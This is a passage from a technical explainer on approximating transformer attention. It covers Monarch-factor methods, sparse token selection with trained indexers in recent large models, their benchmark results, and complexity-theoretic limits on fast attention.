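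How often such collisions occur depends on the text. Suppose all 16,384 queries look up different keys at random places. For any position j, 128 queries share proportions and spread their lookups over 128 key blocks, so blocks average one lookup each, but some get none and others get several. The best Monarch matrix would leave about 37% of the squared error. About 37% of the queries would have a block to themselves and retrieve their value exactly, and the rest would get a blend. This is far better than a low-rank approximation with the same storage but much worse than exact attention. Lookups in real text may collide less, or more if many queries need the same passage.

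### Computing the factors without the matrix

MonarchAttention finds L and R without computing the attention matrix first. The method by Yaras and colleagues starts from a less familiar definition of softmax. For a row of scores z, softmax gives the weights a that maximize

a·z + H(a), where H(a) = −Σ a ln a

The first term is larger when higher scores get more weight, and H, the entropy, is larger when the weights are more even. In the row for "she", the scores are 2, 0, 0 and 1. Putting all the weight on "Ana" gives 2 + 0 = 2, and equal weights give 0.75 + 1.39 = 2.14. The softmax weights give 2.49, the maximum.

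Yaras and colleagues maximize the same quantity over the whole matrix but consider only Monarch matrices:

1. Start with an L that sends each query only to its own block.
2. Hold L fixed and find the best R. For each position j and key block k, average the queries at position j, weighting them by how much they use block k. Score this average against the keys in the block and apply softmax.
3. Hold R fixed and find the best L. Average the keys of each block with the weights in R to get a summary key. Score each query against the summary keys, add the entropy of the weights in R, and apply softmax over the blocks.
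4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then multiply the values by R and by L.

Steps 2 and 3 each have an exact formula, so neither needs a search. A rank-one slice with m rows and b columns takes m + b comparisons instead of m × b. There are n slices, so with blocks of √n tokens, each repetition takes about 2n√n comparisons of d numbers each. At 16,384 tokens, that is 64 times fewer than full attention takes.

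The measured gain is smaller. On an Nvidia A40, one repetition ran 1.4 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 at 256 tokens, 4.5 times at 4,096 and 8.2 times at 16,384.

### Tests without retraining

Yaras and colleagues put MonarchAttention into trained models without further training. In ViT-B, an image classifier with 197 tokens per image, they replaced all 12 attention layers. Accuracy stayed the same with 50% fewer attention operations and fell by 5% with 80% fewer. In RoBERTa-B, tested on finding answers in passages of 384 tokens, they replaced eight of the 12 layers. The score stayed the same with 35% fewer operations and fell by 10 points with 60% fewer.

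The test with the longest texts used BART-B to summarize book chapters. It changed only the six layers of the encoder, which reads the text, and not the decoder, which writes the summary. With MonarchAttention and 8,192 tokens, summaries scored 0.75 points higher on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with human summaries, than with full attention and 2,048 tokens, and took slightly fewer operations. Part of that gain may come from reading four times as much of the chapter, which is also the practical reason to reduce attention's computation. Nyströmformer with 8,192 tokens and a similar number of operations scored worse than full attention.

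Yaras and colleagues used FID, a distance where lower is closer, to compare the outputs of modified versions of the image generator DiT-XL with those of the original. Using MonarchAttention in the first half of the layers gave an FID of 0.39, while using Nyströmformer there gave 8.17.

These are good results for a swap without training, and they support premise 4 at short lengths. But the baselines were all low-rank. Yaras and colleagues left out hashing methods because those run inefficiently on current graphics processors, and they did not test causal masking, which MonarchAttention did not support.

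### Why video suits blocks of rank one

The strongest evidence for Monarch factors comes from video generators. *MonarchRT* (Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Self-Forcing, a model that generates a video in groups of frames, each group depending on the earlier ones. In some sampled heads, 95% of the attention weight was spread over 48% to 84% of the tokens. Keeping only the largest 10% of entries produced poor video even though they were chosen from the exact matrix, and in one example a car was visibly distorted. This is consistent with the finding behind SLA that the many middling weights matter together.

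A low-rank matrix doesn't solve the problem either, because attention in video depends on the tokens' positions. Agarwal and colleagues model the weight between two tokens as a product of three terms, which shrink with distance in width, height and time. They then add a few strong links between related objects. Suppose a video has 2 frames of 3×3 tokens, and the weight halves with each step in width, height or time. The 18×18 matrix then has rank 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, so any lower-rank approximation has some error.

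A Monarch matrix reproduces it exactly. With blocks of three tokens from the same row of a frame, R holds the effect of width and L holds the combined effect of height and time. Each slice has rank one, though the whole matrix has full rank. A distant link between related objects also fits if the slice contains nothing else important. Several links that share one key fit too, as when many tokens attend to the same sink.

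The factors can't represent links that fall in the same slice but have different queries and different keys. Agarwal and colleagues therefore cut each slice into smaller tiles with separate factors. In the four-token example, putting keys 1 and 2 in different tiles removes the conflict. Smaller tiles take more computation but give a better approximation, and with tiles of one entry the method becomes full attention. Untiled Monarch factors don't offer this trade-off, because a smaller m means a larger b.

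The table gives total scores on VBench, a set of automatic measures of video quality. The two trained rows for Wan 2.1 are for a version that generates a video in 4 steps and one that takes 50 steps.

| Model | Full attention | Sparse method | Monarch factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Forcing, no training | 0.836 | 0.799 (best 15% of entries) | 0.839 (90% less computation) |
| Self-Forcing, trained | 0.836 | – | 0.838 (95% less) |
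| Wan 2.1, 4 steps, trained | 0.837 | 0.821 (VSA) | 0.832 (95% less) |
| Wan 2.1, 50 steps, trained | 0.839 | 0.819 (VSA) | 0.835 (95% less) |

MonarchRT computed less of the attention matrix than VSA, a trained method that selects blocks of tokens. Its Monarch factors still kept nearly all the quality, with a small loss in Wan. Training made MonarchRT faster because the alternating updates then needed only one repetition instead of many.

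MonarchRT raised Self-Forcing from 11 to 16 frames per second on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The gain depends on the hardware. For one low-resolution Wan attention workload on a B200, FlashAttention-4 took 4.53 milliseconds, while MonarchRT took 5.97 milliseconds with 95% less computation and 2.41 milliseconds with 97% less.

### The layout is still fixed

The text or video determines the factors, but the designers choose the grid of blocks, and a bad choice lowers quality. In MonarchRT's example of 2 frames of 3×3 tokens, blocks of two would split every row of three, so most slices would no longer have rank one. In a real video, a misaligned grid with 10.6% as many numbers as the full matrix scrambled small patches of the picture, while an aligned grid with only 8.6% did not.

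Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VMonarch*, ran into the same problem in Wan. They use one block per frame. When they tried two frames per block, the video changed abruptly every two frames, and fine-tuning did not fix it. They also found that the first frame, which serves as an attention sink, came out blurred, so they recompute it with full attention.

After fine-tuning, VMonarch's videos scored close to full attention on most measures. At 61 frames, VMonarch scored 65.6 for image aesthetics against 66.1 for full attention, and 93.2 for subject consistency against 94.2, but 62.5 for amount of motion against 68.1. Liang and colleagues write that fine-tuning restored motion to above the original level. It did exceed full attention at 141 frames, but not at 61. VMonarch's attention ran more than five times as fast as FlashAttention-2 at 62,000 tokens.

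They describe attention in video generators as sparse, while Agarwal and colleagues say that it is not reliably sparse. Both say it has high rank and a regular structure in space and time, which Monarch factors exploit.

Text has no such grid. A block boundary every 128 tokens can fall in the middle of a sentence, and adding one word at the start moves every later token to a new position in its block. That changes which queries have to share proportions, though the meaning of the text is nearly the same. Fixed-distance patterns, such as attending to the previous token, still fit well, but retrieval heads are harder to fit because their targets depend on content.

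### What language models would need

A causal mask can't simply be added to MonarchAttention. Step 2 averages queries from all blocks, so an earlier token's weights would depend on later tokens. Also, a query in the key's own block may attend only to the keys before it, while queries in later blocks may attend to the whole block, and a single set of proportions can't satisfy both constraints. Video generators like Self-Forcing avoid much of this trouble because they generate groups of frames at once, and tokens within a group may attend to one another.

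The saving also disappears when a model writes one token at a time, because it comes from many queries sharing each set of proportions, and each step has only one new query. Working out that query's proportions in all 128 blocks takes 16,384 comparisons, as many as exact attention. The model could reuse proportions from earlier queries, but they would predate the question, like the contents of a relay token. Monarch factors could therefore speed up reading a prompt, if someone solved the masking problem, but not retrieving a passkey as the model writes its answer.

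The tests so far leave a gap where the argument most needs evidence:

| Method | Longest input in a quality test | Test on a causal language model |
|---|---|---|
| FMMformer | About 4,000 tokens | Yes, with 40 million parameters |
| Scatterbrain | About 4,000 tokens | Yes, a small model on Wikipedia text |
| ELSAA | 65,536 tokens | No, only causal classifiers |
| MonarchAttention | 8,192 tokens | No |
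| MonarchRT | 81 frames of video | No |
| VMonarch | 141 frames of video | No |

Both language-model tests come from 2021, and in both the sum of sparse and low-rank parts did worse than full attention. Heidari and colleagues list pretraining a language model as future work. None of the six methods has a published test on long text in a language model as large as those companies deploy.

Premise 4 therefore has good support for video, because the designers know the grid. In language, it remains unproven for factorizations. Large language models that compute their approximation from the text, such as MiniMax-M3, instead select entries for each query.

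## Choosing what each query reads

Selection methods use a search that takes less compute than full attention to find tokens for each query, then compute exact softmax attention over only those tokens. In most current designs, a small network called an indexer scores the earlier tokens and selects the k with the highest scores.

Suppose k = 2 for the query of "she" in the example with "Ana". Its scores are 2, 0, 0 and 1, so a good indexer picks "Ana" and "she". Their exponentials, 7.39 and 2.72, add up to 10.11, and softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 0.61 and 0.225. The output becomes (7.85, 0), compared with (6.55, 1.24) under full attention. "Ana" still has the largest weight, but the small contributions from "ran" and "home" are lost.

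### From hashing to trained indexers

*Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues, 2026) lists Reformer (2020) and Routing Transformer (2021) among the early methods that chose tokens by content. Reformer hashes queries and keys, and each query attends only to keys with the same hash code. Routing Transformer learns cluster centres instead, and each query attends only to keys in its cluster.

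Using more hashes finds more of the matching keys but also makes each query read more unrelated ones. Suppose a hash records the signs of a vector's dot products with eight random directions. Two perpendicular vectors share all eight signs with probability (½)⁸, or 0.4%, and two vectors 30 degrees apart share them with probability (5/6)⁸, or 23%. One hash therefore misses a good match about three times out of four. With ten hashes, each using new random directions, a query finds the match 93% of the time but also reads about 4% of the unrelated keys, or 38,000 in a text of a million tokens.

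Training can't directly improve how a hash selects tokens, as Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LongCat Sparse Attention*. They credit two methods from 2025, Native Sparse Attention and MoBA, with making the search trainable. Both cut the text into blocks of consecutive tokens, score the blocks and read the highest-scoring ones in full. MoBA compares the query with the average key of each block. Native Sparse Attention learns a compressed key for each block, and it also reads the compressed blocks and a sliding window.

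MoBA ranks blocks by the query's average score over their keys, so it can miss a block that contains one strong match. Suppose a query scores 12 on one key in a block of 128 and 0 on the other 127, and scores 0.5 on every key in a second block. The averages are 0.09 and 0.5, so MoBA ranks the second block higher even though it has no strong match.

DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2025 and uses in its V3.2 model, scores every token separately. The score of an earlier token for the current query is

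Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ·k)

The sum runs over the indexer's heads. Head j computes a short query qⱼ and a weight wⱼ from the current token, then compares qⱼ with a short key k, which is computed from the earlier token and shared by all the indexer's heads. In the softmax step, every head in the layer attends to the same 2,048 tokens, those with the highest scores. With a context of 128,000 tokens, this skips 98.4% of the text.

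DeepSeek trains the indexer in two stages. First, it freezes a model with full attention and trains the indexer to predict where the model's heads put their attention weight. Then it turns selection on and trains the indexer and the model together.

Zan and colleagues, who work on Meituan's LongCat models, compared DeepSeek's method with full attention in a model with 69 billion parameters. On HELMET, a set of long-context tasks that includes retrieval, summaries and answers with citations, DeepSeek's method averaged 58.60 and full attention 58.50. Neither was consistently ahead on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

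Reading single tokens from scattered places is slow, however. Zan and colleagues estimate that it uses only about 4.5% of the memory speed their processors can reach. Reading blocks of consecutive tokens uses memory much better, which is one reason MiniMax returned to them.

### MiniMax Sparse Attention

MiniMax uses this method in M3, the model that followed M2's return to full attention. The test model in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* has 64 query heads that share 4 key–value heads, so the query heads form four groups of 16. For a token at position 1,000,000, each layer does the following:

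1. Each group computes one short index query from the token. Every earlier token has one short index key, which all four groups use.
2. Each group takes the dot product of its index query with every earlier index key.
3. The score of a block of 128 tokens is the highest score of any token in it. In the example above, the block with the real match now wins by 12 to 0.5.
4. Each group keeps 16 blocks. One is always the block that contains the token itself, and the others are the highest-scoring.
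5. The 16 heads of the group compute exact softmax attention over the tokens in those blocks.

A head therefore reads at most 16 × 128 = 2,048 of the 1,000,000 tokens, or about 0.2%. The four groups choose their blocks separately, except that all of them must include the local block, so a layer could read up to 61 different blocks, or 0.8% of the text. The choices overlap more in the trained model, where all the groups that MiniMax plotted also chose the first block of the text, which acts as an attention sink. They differed in which distant blocks they chose.

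The ordinary training loss can't teach the indexer to choose. A small change in an index score usually leaves the same 16 blocks selected, so the model's prediction doesn't change and the indexer gets no gradient. MiniMax adds a second loss that compares two sets of weights over the selected tokens. P is the average of the attention weights of the group's 16 heads, and P′ is the softmax of the index scores. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

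Σ P ln(P/P′)

If the heads put weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens and the indexer predicts 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is 0.18. The loss falls to zero when the predicted weights match those of the heads.

This loss updates only the two matrices that make the index queries and keys. When MiniMax let it update the rest of a pilot model too, training sometimes diverged within a few hundred steps, and scores on short texts gradually declined. According to MiniMax, a model can lower this loss by simplifying its own attention until the indexer can predict it easily.

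For the first 40 billion training tokens, the model uses full attention while the indexer learns to imitate it. Attention patterns change fastest at the start of training, when an untrained indexer would send the heads to nearly random blocks. The warm-up also matters because the second loss covers only the selected tokens once selection begins. An indexer that never picks a certain kind of passage then gets no signal that the heads would have used it. The rule about the local block also stops the indexer from leaving out a token's immediate neighbourhood.

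### Where the 28-fold saving comes from

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* counts the operations as follows, where H is the number of query heads, G the number of groups, d the length of a query and d′ the length of an index query:

- full attention: 2Hdn²
- selection: Gd′n² + 4Hdn × 2,048

For each pair of tokens, a head uses two operations per component to compute the score and two more to add up the values. The causal mask removes half the pairs, so the factor for full attention is 2 instead of 4. The indexer computes only scores, so its factor is 1.

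With H = 64, G = 4, d = d′ = 128 and n = 2²⁰ (1,048,576 tokens), the operations per token are:

| Part | Formula | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 2 × 64 × 128 × 1,048,576 | 17.18 billion |
| Indexer | 4 × 128 × 1,048,576 | 0.54 billion |
| Reading the selected blocks | 4 × 64 × 128 × 2,048 | 0.07 billion |

The published reduction is 28.4-fold (17.18 divided by 0.604). The indexer accounts for 89% of the remaining 0.604 because it still compares every query with every earlier key, so the reduction can never exceed 32-fold, however long the text. On Nvidia H800 processors at a million tokens, the measured gain was 14.2-fold for reading a prompt and 7.6-fold for writing.

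### Comparison with full attention

MiniMax trained three versions of a model with 109 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each. The first used full attention throughout, the second used selection once the warm-up ended, and the third switched from full attention to selection after 2.6 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Selection from the start | Selection added later |
|---|---|---|---|
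| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| TriviaQA | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 75.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 |
| RULER, 8,000 tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The model trained with selection from the start beat full attention on 24 of the 30 accuracy tests in the full comparison. It scored lower on BBH, TriviaQA, ARC Challenge, BigCodeBench, MBPP and MMMU, by at most 1.1 points. The converted model scored lower than full attention on 15 tests and higher on 14.

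For longer texts, MiniMax trained the converted model on another 140 billion tokens and tested it at 128,000:

| Test at 128,000 tokens | Full attention | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| HELMET, average | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| HELMET, learning from examples | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| HELMET, ranking and using retrieved passages | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| RULER, average | 72.0 | 72.1 |
| RULER, several lookups | 96.6 | 98.9 |
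| RULER, most common words | 46.4 | 45.0 |
| RULER, questions about passages | 47.8 | 46.8 |
| RULER, tracking variables | 97.8 | 96.8 |

Selection did better at lookups and worse on most tasks that combine information from many places in the text. The losses are small enough to be noise, but they occur on the kind of task where the argument against sparse attention predicts them. The test also stopped at 128,000 tokens, where a head reads 1.6% of the text. At a million tokens, a head would read about 0.2%.

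In a pilot experiment with 10-billion-parameter models, MiniMax compared a fixed attention pattern with one that depends on the input. For the fixed pattern, it removed the indexer and let each query read the first block and the most recent tokens, with the same budget of 2,048. The models were otherwise identical, and on text from agent tasks the one with the fixed pattern had higher perplexity throughout training.

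### DeepSeek-V4 compresses before it reads

DeepSeek's report on its V4 models (2026) describes a design that shortens the text before any query searches it. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, accepts a million tokens, and uses full attention in none of its 61 layers. The first two layers are heavily compressed, and the rest alternate between two kinds.

A compressed sparse layer merges every four tokens into one entry, which serves as both key and value. The model computes the merging weights from the tokens, separately for each of the entry's 512 components. Each merge also includes the previous four tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap. An indexer like V3.2's then scores the 250,000 entries of a million-token text, and each query reads the 1,024 with the highest scores. Those entries stand for about 4,096 tokens, or 0.4% of the text.

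A heavily compressed layer merges every 128 tokens into one entry and has no indexer, so each query reads all 7,800 or so entries. In both kinds of layer, queries also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

The heavily compressed layer is close to a low-rank method. Leaving out the recent tokens, the matrix that multiplies a single component of the values is the product of an n×(n/128) table of attention weights and an (n/128)×n table of merging weights, so its rank is at most n/128. Linformer's matrix has the same form, but in this layer the merging weights depend on the text and the cap on rank grows with the text's length, from 1,000 at 128,000 tokens to about 7,800 at a million.

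A growing budget avoids some of the problems of a constant one, but computation still grows with n², though 128 times more slowly. As with relay tokens, however, the model merges the tokens before it processes the question, so a passkey survives only if the merging weights already give it enough weight. The compressed sparse layers can find such details more easily because each of their entries covers only a few tokens.

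DeepSeek tested the models at a million tokens on MRCR, which asks for one of several similar passages, and on CorpusQA, which it considers closer to real use:

| Test at 1 million tokens | V4-Pro without reasoning | V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 44.7 | 83.5 | 76.3 | 92.9 |
| CorpusQA | 35.6 | 62.0 | 53.8 | 71.7 |

V4's scores on MRCR are stable up to 128,000 tokens and decline beyond that. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the other companies' models differ from V4 in nearly everything, and V4 differs from V3.2 in its residual connections, optimizer, data and size as well as its attention. But the scores show that a model without any full-attention layer can compete at a million tokens. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per generated token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs,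 although it has more active parameters.

### Searching without scanning everything

The indexer becomes the bottleneck as texts grow. Zan and colleagues timed a layer of DeepSeek Sparse Attention while the model generated one token. Reading the 2,048 selected tokens took about 0.1 milliseconds at every length. The indexer took 0.03 milliseconds at 4,000 tokens and 0.93 milliseconds at a million, which was 90% of the total. Kubicek and colleagues measured GLM-5.3-Flash reading a prompt of 10 million tokens and found that the indexer's share was 98%.

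Grouping the keys in advance lets a query score one representative per group. Another Meituan team, Zhang, Xiao and Zhang (2026), in *LongCat Recall Sparse Attention*, built such an index:

1. Whenever 1,024 new tokens have arrived, the program splits their index keys into two halves that point in different directions. It splits each half again, and continues until it has groups of eight.
2. It stores the average key of each group and packs every eight groups into a page of 64 tokens.
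3. A query scores the group averages. The score of a page is the highest among its eight groups, so one good group is enough to bring the page in.
4. The query takes the best pages and adds the first 64 tokens, the last 512 and any that the program has not yet indexed. It scores each of these tokens individually and reads the top 2,048.

At 2²⁰ tokens this replaces a million comparisons per query with about 131,000, plus those on the chosen pages. Selection ran 4.7 times faster than DeepSeek's full scan. Selection and attention together ran 35.6 times faster than full attention, compared with 12.7 times for DeepSeek's method. The whole model ran about 1.9 times faster than with DeepSeek's method.

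Average scores barely changed across ten reading tasks. Qwen3-4B averaged 45.19 with full attention, 45.11 with DeepSeek's scan and 45.04 with the index, and a 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan model gave a similar result. Both selection methods scored below full attention on MuSiQue, a multi-hop test, with both models, but they scored above it on 2WikiMQA, another multi-hop test.

For longer texts, Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention weight the index recovers, counting only tokens that a full scan would have selected. They set the number of pages so that the index recovers 95% of this weight on average. Grouping keys by direction recovered 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points more of the weight on distant tokens than grouping neighbours did.

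Kubicek and colleagues let the search skip most of the representatives too. Their method, Latent Sparse Attention, groups similar keys within each stretch of 512 tokens into buckets of about eight. In the flat version, a query scores the centre of every bucket. In the tree version, buckets are grouped into larger buckets, and a query keeps only the most promising ones at each level, so the work per query grows with the logarithm of n. In both versions, the query then reads up to 4,096 distant tokens, plus the first 4 and the last 512, which is less than 0.05% of a 10-million-token text.

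The method was added to two trained models, and only the small index matrices were trained. Qwen3.8-27B normally uses full attention in its global layers, while GLM-5.3-Flash already selects blocks of four tokens. The table gives times for the flat version on Nvidia H200 processors.

| Model and length | Wait for first word, original | Wait for first word, with buckets | Time per word piece, original | Time per word piece, with buckets |
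|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, 1 million | 65 s | 43 s | 9.1 ms | 9.1 ms |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 10 million | 4,582 s | 498 s | 32.1 ms | 11.2 ms |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 1 million | 18 s | 17 s | 8.2 ms | 7.7 ms |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 10 million | 452 s | 202 s | 17.9 ms | 8.5 ms |

The buckets help little at a million tokens. On Qwen, a plain scan of blocks of four tokens was faster at that length, cutting the wait to 28 seconds.

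The flat version's accuracy stayed within 5 points of full attention on Qwen up to a million tokens. At 10 million it scored 63.9 on RULER, compared with 59.9 for full attention. On GLM it stayed within 3 points of the model's own selection up to a million tokens and trailed by up to 8 points between 2 and 5 million. The 10-million results are uncertain because both models were far beyond their advertised context lengths and each task had only 20 prompts. Reading less may also have helped Qwen by removing distractions, in which case its higher score would be little evidence of how well a model trained for that length would do with full attention.

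The tree version lost more than the flat one, scoring 55.8 on RULER with GLM at 10 million tokens, compared with 66.8. A tree over blocks of neighbouring tokens did worse than a tree over similar keys. At a million tokens it scored about 63 on both models, while the tree over similar keys scored 78 on Qwen and 88 on GLM. Worst-case bounds make a fast search that works on every input unlikely, so these savings depend on keys that cluster well.

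### When an answer needs many tokens

A constant k is a weakness in tasks such as counting. The server log in the earlier example has 1,000 error lines in a million tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2's budget of 2,048 single tokens has room for one token from each error line. MiniMax's budget is also 2,048 tokens, but divided into 16 blocks. If the error lines are evenly spaced, each block contains at most one, so a head can read at most 16 of them, and all the heads of a layer together at most 61.

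A model could get around this by keeping a running count as it reads, but only if it has learned to count errors before anyone asks. A model that reasons in writing can also work through the log in sections, making a new selection for each token it writes. V4-Pro's score on CorpusQA rose from 35.6 to 62.0 with reasoning, but full-attention models also gain from reasoning, so the extra selections may not be the cause.

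Tests so far show smaller losses than the example suggests. MiniMax's model lost 1.4 points on finding the most common words, whereas the window version of M2 had lost 18 points on a similar test. Kubicek and colleagues found that this task and the harder lookups declined most with length for every method, including full attention. Summaries did not suffer in Zan and colleagues' experiments. LongCat's version of selection scored 36.5 on HELMET's summaries, against 36.4 for full attention, and 49.1 against 48.5 in a model with 560 billion parameters. A model writing a summary can select a different part of the text for each new word. Video generation is a harder case, because keeping only the largest entries spoiled the picture.

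Zan and colleagues gave each query a budget of 2,048 tokens but reserved part of it for the most recent tokens and a few sinks. Retrieval at 128,000 tokens was as good as with full attention when half the budget was reserved, but dropped clearly when three quarters was, which left about 500 tokens to choose freely. Kubicek and colleagues found that a budget of 4,096 tokens held accuracy beyond a million tokens better than smaller budgets did. On GLM, they used 2,048 below that length and 4,096 above it. The budget a model needs therefore seems to grow with the text, though far more slowly than the text itself.

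Larger blocks did little harm in MiniMax's tests. When each query read 2,048 tokens in total, blocks of 32, 64 and 128 tokens scored 66.1, 65.3 and 64.6 on RULER at 32,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens the largest blocks did best. Neither length is a severe test, since 2,048 tokens are about a quarter of the shorter text and a sixteenth of the longer.

The layer also can't recover a token the indexer missed, because softmax gives that token no weight. Another layer or a later token may still attend to it. A larger budget helps only if the indexer ranked the missed token just below the cutoff.

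Zan and colleagues ran into this problem when they shared one indexer among several layers to save computation. In texts of 128,000 tokens, the model found 96% of the requested lines with two layers per indexer and 82% with four. Doubling the four-layer version's budget to 4,096 did not repair its loss on long texts. The score was 70% when two layers shared an indexer that had learned to serve only one of them. The problem barely showed in average training loss, which was less than 0.002 worse with four layers per indexer.

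A two-step search can miss relevant tokens at either step. Zan and colleagues also tried a coarse step that discards most pages before the indexer scores single tokens. On retrieval at 128,000 tokens, the model scored 80% when the coarse step kept 16,000 tokens and 84% when it kept 32,000. The early layers were the most sensitive, so the final design leaves the coarse step out of the first four indexers. In the later indexers, the step keeps 128,000 tokens, so it saves time only on texts longer than about 200,000. An average recall of 95%, like the target for LongCat's recall index, has a similar risk. Losing 5% of the weight is harmless if it is spread over many unimportant tokens, but not if it lies on the passkey.

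### Selection from the start or selection added later

In MiniMax's comparison, the model trained with selection from the start beat the converted model on 24 of the 30 accuracy tests and tied on one. It led by 7 points on RULER at 8,000 tokens and by about 2 at 32,000. The converted model did better on three of four perplexity measurements on agent and exam tasks, each by 0.003 or less. MiniMax suggests that a model trained with selection adapts its representations to it. That is plausible, but the evidence is one training run of each kind. The model trained with selection from the start also beat full attention by 12.8 points on a test of reading web pages. Selection is unlikely to explain so large a gain, so some of the other differences may come from chance too.

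Zan and colleagues found that switching to selection earlier or later in long-context training made no measurable difference. They did not train a model with selection from the beginning, so the two results are compatible. They also suggest that adding selection late is much safer than adding windows late, which damaged M2's retrieval.

Large models described as training with selection from the start first train briefly with full attention. MiniMax's model used full attention for its first 40 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's smaller V4 model used it for the first trillion of its 32 trillion tokens.

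Kubicek and colleagues avoided the warm-up, but at a much smaller scale. They trained hybrids of about 500 million parameters, with one attention layer for every three layers of linear attention, first on texts of 4,000 tokens and then on 128,000. The hybrids differed only in their attention layers, and every sparse version read about 2,560 tokens per query. PISA, one of the alternatives, searches a tree of blocks.

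| Attention layers | RULER, 4,000 tokens | RULER, 32,000 | RULER, 128,000 | Final loss on long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 53.9 | 38.1 | 34.7 | 1.085 |
| Latent Sparse Attention | 52.2 | 38.4 | 32.2 | 1.085 |
| PISA | 56.2 | 26.6 | 14.6 | 1.100 |
| Native Sparse Attention | 39.4 | 25.2 | 19.2 | 1.117 |
| Sliding window | 26.7 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 1.154 |

The sparse methods have matching budgets, so the gap between the window and the others comes from letting the text decide what each query reads. At 128,000 tokens, the gap between block selection and Latent Sparse Attention is almost as large, so choosing well matters about as much as choosing by content at all. The models are tiny and even full attention scores only 34.7, but this is the only experiment here that compares a fixed pattern, several kinds of selection and full attention in models trained on the same data.

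## Speed limits that apply to every approximation

The experiments so far tested premise 4 on ordinary texts and videos. A stronger form of the premise is that some method is fast and reasonably accurate on every input. Several proofs show that no such method exists if a widely held conjecture about a much older problem is true.

### Two problems that seem to need brute force

The conjecture is the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 2001. It concerns puzzles with N yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₅ is false, or x₉ is true". Solving one means deciding whether some assignment of the variables meets every condition. Trying all assignments takes 2^N steps. If SETH is true, then for any c below 1, even 0.99, no algorithm can solve all such puzzles in 2^(cN) steps once each condition may mention enough variables.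 Nobody has proved SETH, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP.

The orthogonal vectors problem links SETH to attention. The problem is to decide whether any two of n vectors of 0s and 1s have a dot product of 0. If each vector records which key words a document contains, two vectors are orthogonal when their documents share no key words. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps. If SETH is true, then for every exponent below 2, such as 1.99, there is a constant c such that no algorithm can solve every case with vectors of c log n components in n^1.99 steps.

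To see the connection, split the N variables of a puzzle into two halves. Each half has 2^(N/2) possible assignments. For each of them, write a vector with one component per condition: 0 if the assignment already meets the condition, and 1 if it doesn't. Two vectors from different halves are orthogonal exactly when their assignments together meet every condition. With n = 2^(N/2) vectors per half, an algorithm that took n^1.99 steps would solve the puzzle in 2^(0.995N), which contradicts SETH. (The full proof also needs a way to limit the number of conditions.)

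### Solving the problem with an attention layer

A fast way to compute attention would also solve the orthogonal vectors problem quickly. The example below shows why, using dummy keys to set a threshold, a technique from *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026).

Take two lists of four documents and three possible key words:

```
A1 = (1, 1, 0)     B1 = (1, 1, 0)
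A2 = (0, 1, 1)     B2 = (0, 1, 1)
A3 = (1, 1, 1)     B3 = (1, 0, 1)
A4 = (1, 0, 1)     B4 = (0, 0, 1)
```

Only A1 and B4 have no key word in common. Attention finds this out as follows:

1. Turn each A vector a into the query (a, 1), and each B vector b into the key (−3 ln 4 × b, 2 ln 4). Two documents that share x key words then get the score (2 − 3x) ln 4.
2. Add four dummy keys made of zeros. Their score is 0 with every query, so each contributes e⁰ = 1 to the row's total.
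3. Give the B documents the value 1 and the dummies the value 0. The output for a query is then the share of its attention weight that falls on B documents.
4. Compute attention. A pair that shares no key word contributes 4² = 16, a pair that shares one contributes ¼, and a pair that shares two contributes 1/256.

| Query | Key words shared with B1, B2, B3, B4 | Sum over the B documents | Output: sum / (sum + 4) |
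|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 16.50 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| A3 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| A4 | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 0.75 | 0.16 |

An output above ½ means there is an orthogonal pair. With n documents per list, n dummies and ln n in place of ln 4, the output is at least n/(n + 1) if the query has an orthogonal partner and at most 1/(n + 1) if it has none. At n = 1,000 these bounds are about 0.999 and 0.001, so an error of up to 0.49 still leaves the two cases distinguishable. Setting up the queries and keys takes only about n steps per component. Any method that computed attention to within 0.49 in n^1.99 steps for every input would therefore solve the orthogonal vectors problem in about the same time.

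### Where attention becomes hard

The example needs sharp scores, and how sharp they are turns out to decide the matter. Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, located the threshold. They divide the scores by d instead of √d, let d grow in proportion to log n, and assume that no entry of a query or key is larger than B. They proved two results:

- If B grows more slowly than √(log n), an algorithm can compute attention in n^(1+o(1)) steps, which is n times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. The error in every output entry is at most 1/n^c, for any c chosen in advance.
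- If B is a large enough multiple of √(log n), and d a large enough multiple of log n, SETH rules out every algorithm that takes n^1.99 steps and keeps the error below a certain power of 1/n. The same holds for any other exponent below 2, with different constants.

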